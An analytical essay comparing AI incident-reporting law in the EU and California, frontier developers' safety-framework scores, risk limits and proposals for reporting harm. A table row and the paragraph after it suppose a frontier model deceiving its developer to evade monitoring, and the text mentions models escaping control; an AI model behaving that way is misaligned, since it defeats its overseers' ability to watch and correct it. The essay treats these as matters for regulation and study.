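The EU defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers catastrophes and frontier models that escape control. New York's lawmakers had planned to base their definition on critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but adopted California's in the final act.

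The wording of the causal link makes a large difference to what companies have to report:

| Event | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives dieting advice that nobody follows | No, because there is no harm | No |
| A user follows the advice and needs hospital treatment | Yes, if the advice led to serious harm, even indirectly | No, unless it is part of a catastrophe |
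| A hiring program illegally rejects women | Yes, as a breach of fundamental-rights law | No |
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but injure nobody | Doubtful, since the only loss is the developer's | No |
| Thieves use the copied weights in an attack that kills somebody | Yes, if the model led to the death | Yes, if the theft resulted in the death |
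| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this | No, because there is no harm yet | Yes, if this materially increased the risk of catastrophe |

An event that meets the EU's definition of a serious incident still goes unreported if the law doesn't cover the system. For example, an eating-disorder chatbot might not count as high-risk, and the model behind it might not be classified as having systemic risk.

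The word "indirectly" extends the duty to cases in which a person makes the final decision, such as when a risk score leads a doctor to withhold medicine and the patient becomes seriously ill. It also makes the limits of the duty less clear, since almost any serious harm has many indirect causes.

Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The law doesn't say what percentage counts as a reasonable likelihood, which matters when the evidence is statistical. In the invented example of suicides among heavy chatbot users, each of the 15 deaths had a one-in-three chance of being due to a chatbot, assuming that chatbots never prevent a suicide. If one in three is a reasonable likelihood, a provider under this duty should report all 15 deaths, including 10 that the chatbot didn't cause. If it isn't, and there is no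 other evidence, the provider should report none of them, although the chatbot caused five.

The lower standard is better for finding problems, because an authority can investigate only the deaths it hears about and can dismiss a report after investigating it. Researchers using the reports would have to remember that many describe harms AI did not cause. A company also has an incentive not to look hard for a link, because if it doesn't find one, it may have nothing to report.

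The last row of the table requires a different kind of causal judgement. Nobody has been hurt, so an incident record can't show that the model's deception increased the risk of a catastrophe. To judge that, the developer needs an account of how a model that evades monitoring could later cause one. The duty to report an incident under this part of California's law therefore depends on a pathway model, even if it is unwritten.

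### Who reports, and who reads the reports

In Europe, providers of high-risk systems report incidents to national authorities. They have 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 after a death and 15 in other cases. Under the July amendment, some providers report instead to the AI Office, which must pass the relevant information to a national authority. This applies to many systems from companies that also built the underlying model, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Frontier developers in California have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

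California required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026, although Mengesha and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction outside the EU did. They are right that the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models applies to the companies that provide the models, not those that deploy them. If a company like Cass builds a chatbot on another company's model, and the chatbot harms somebody but isn't high-risk, only the model's provider might have a duty to report the harm, and that provider may never hear about it.

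These reports go to authorities, so the AIID's editors can't count on seeing them. An authority could help outside researchers by publishing anonymised summaries and the number of people who used each kind of system.

The reporting form also affects what people can learn from a report. Sidhu and colleagues compare the Commission's draft form for high-risk systems with the OECD's common reporting framework. The Commission first asks "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves definite root causes for a final report. The OECD asks from the start whether AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and offers categories such as human error, overreliance and intentional misuse.

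The Commission's order seems better for an urgent report. A company with two days to describe a power failure often won't know the cause, and if it has to tick a box, its guess may end up in the statistics. The OECD's categories would be useful in the final report, when the company has had time to examine its logs.

The OECD's form is also better at identifying victims. The Commission's form focuses on users, whereas the OECD asks about groups such as children, businesses and trade unions. In Li and colleagues' study of generative AI incidents, most of the people harmed had not used the system, so a form that focuses on users could miss most victims of such incidents.

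### How well companies model risk

California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which is a policy for managing catastrophic risk. The EU's code requires signatories to supply one to the AI Office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that met every criterion to the highest standard would score 100%.

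The overall scores were low:

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

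Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, which is part of identifying risks, and xAI scored 31%. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Meta's framework describes specific scenarios, including an automated attack on a well-protected company network, and commits the company to mapping the causal pathways to each catastrophe it considers. No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were.

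A company can describe a danger well without planning to do much about it. xAI, for example, came second on risk modelling but last on treating risks. The companies were also poor at looking for risks they hadn't already listed, with none scoring above 10%. Incident records could help, because a company could review new cases every few months and check whether its framework covers each one.

The scores measure what companies promise in one document, so they may not reflect good private procedures or broken promises. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual documentation. The assessment also covers a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which develops the kind of risk modelling they reward and helped write the framework of the technology company G42,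 one of the twelve assessed. They have published the reasons for every score, so readers can check for bias.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that companies could do much better now. This conclusion is reasonable for governance, where a company can copy a rival's rule about who may stop a release, but less convincing for risk analysis, where the best practices combined would score only 39%.

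California's law may discourage companies from making more specific safety commitments. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A company that promises to pause development above a specific level of risk therefore risks a fine that it could probably avoid by saying only that it "may consider" pausing. Regulators who want specific commitments will have to require them, as well as punish companies for breaking voluntary ones.

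### Comparing a risk estimate with a legal limit

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also largely from SaferAI, proposes a stricter system. Developers would model the routes to harm and estimate the risk, independent experts would audit their work, and a regulator would compare the result with a limit set in advance. The paper argues that tests of a model's capabilities can't replace these estimates, because capability is only one source of risk. For example, a model that is good at writing malware does more damage if many criminals can use it and their targets have weak defences.

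An obvious objection to limits based on modeled risk is that the estimates are less precise than they look. Suppose a regulator allows a new model to add at most $30 million a year to the damage from ransomware. One panel of experts puts the increase at $10 million, and another at $100 million. SaferAI's human and simulated experts sometimes differed by at least this much. A company that could choose its own panel could probably find one whose estimate was below the limit.

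Independent auditors would make this harder, but they can't supply data that doesn't exist. A regulator could also require that even the top of a company's plausible range fall below the limit. That protects the public if the range is estimated honestly, and it gives the company a reason to pay for better evidence, which might narrow the range. It would also block some safe models.

The paper describes another way to rely less on uncertain numbers, which is to combine estimates of probability with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. It found this combination in all five fields it examined: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. An AI regulator could do the same for simple software permissions. For example, it could forbid an AI assistant from sending confidential files to an outside address without a person's approval, however unlikely the developer thinks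 a leak is. Fixed requirements are harder to apply to a model's own behaviour, because nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never produce a certain kind of answer.

### Rival plans for reporting harm

Researchers and officials also disagree about which incidents companies should report. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal by Dixon and Frase at CSET for mandatory reporting of all AI incidents, however minor, including near misses. The argument is that some harms look trivial one at a time but are serious in total, as with the shopping assistant that overcharges each customer by $3.

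However, reading the reports could take an enormous amount of time. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 chatbots gave about 4 million harmful responses to Americans who sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If each response required a report and an official spent ten minutes on it, reading them all would take about 670,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 330 people, and that would cover only one kind of harm in one country. A less demanding rule would require detailed reports only for deaths and serious injuries. For minor harms, it would require totals and a random sample of cases for officials to examine.

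*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a more flexible system, modelled on the reporting of side effects in medicine. Regulators would not have to list every harm in advance, so they could discover ones they hadn't expected. They could also ask for more documents after a serious incident than after a minor one. The report argues that companies' costs would be limited because they pay only when something goes wrong. This underestimates the cost, since a company that wants to explain an incident has to keep logs even when nothing goes wrong. But the general argument holds, because avoiding one recall could save enough money to cover a lot of record-keeping.

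In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that governments should begin with security incidents alone. After eight years of work on the AIID, he admits that companies and governments have not shared incident data as he had hoped. Companies fear that lawyers will use a frank account of a failure against them in court. Governments find it politically difficult to collect data that makes powerful companies easier to sue. Security is easier because governments have long helped to catalogue software flaws, and most people agree that this benefits everyone. Once officials have some experience, they can extend the system to other kinds of harm. McGregor sees some promise in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, which would define kinds of incident and begin with voluntary measures.

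This plan is realistic and would suit attacks such as the one that could steal data through Microsoft's Copilot. But it would leave out much of the harm recorded in the AIID, including the errors and bias that were common in Hoffmann's sample. A security database would not have helped disabled people in Arkansas, for example. McGregor also warns that methods from computer security fit other incidents badly, so governments might have to rebuild much of the system when they extend it. If they start with security, they should set a date for adding injuries and deaths.

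His advice to companies is more troubling. He recommends that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. Engineers would learn what to fix, which is valuable. But if the lawyers avoid added liability by keeping the causes of a failure out of written records, an injured person may lose the best evidence of what happened, and engineers at other companies will learn nothing.

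Regulators can reduce companies' fear in other ways. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps, but a claimant's lawyers may still want to use the company's explanation of the cause. Lawmakers could also bar claimants from using the report in court but let them use the original logs and messages. Companies could then write frankly about what went wrong, and injured users would still have the evidence that existed before the report.

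Confidentiality also matters to users, because the logs needed to explain a chatbot's behaviour may contain their private conversations. Removing names does not always protect them. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. A regulator can often manage without the full conversation. To find out whether a software update caused a series of bad replies, it mainly needs the dates, version numbers and replies. It could leave the rest with the company, under an order not to delete it, and ask for a particular conversation only when an investigation depends on what the user wrote.
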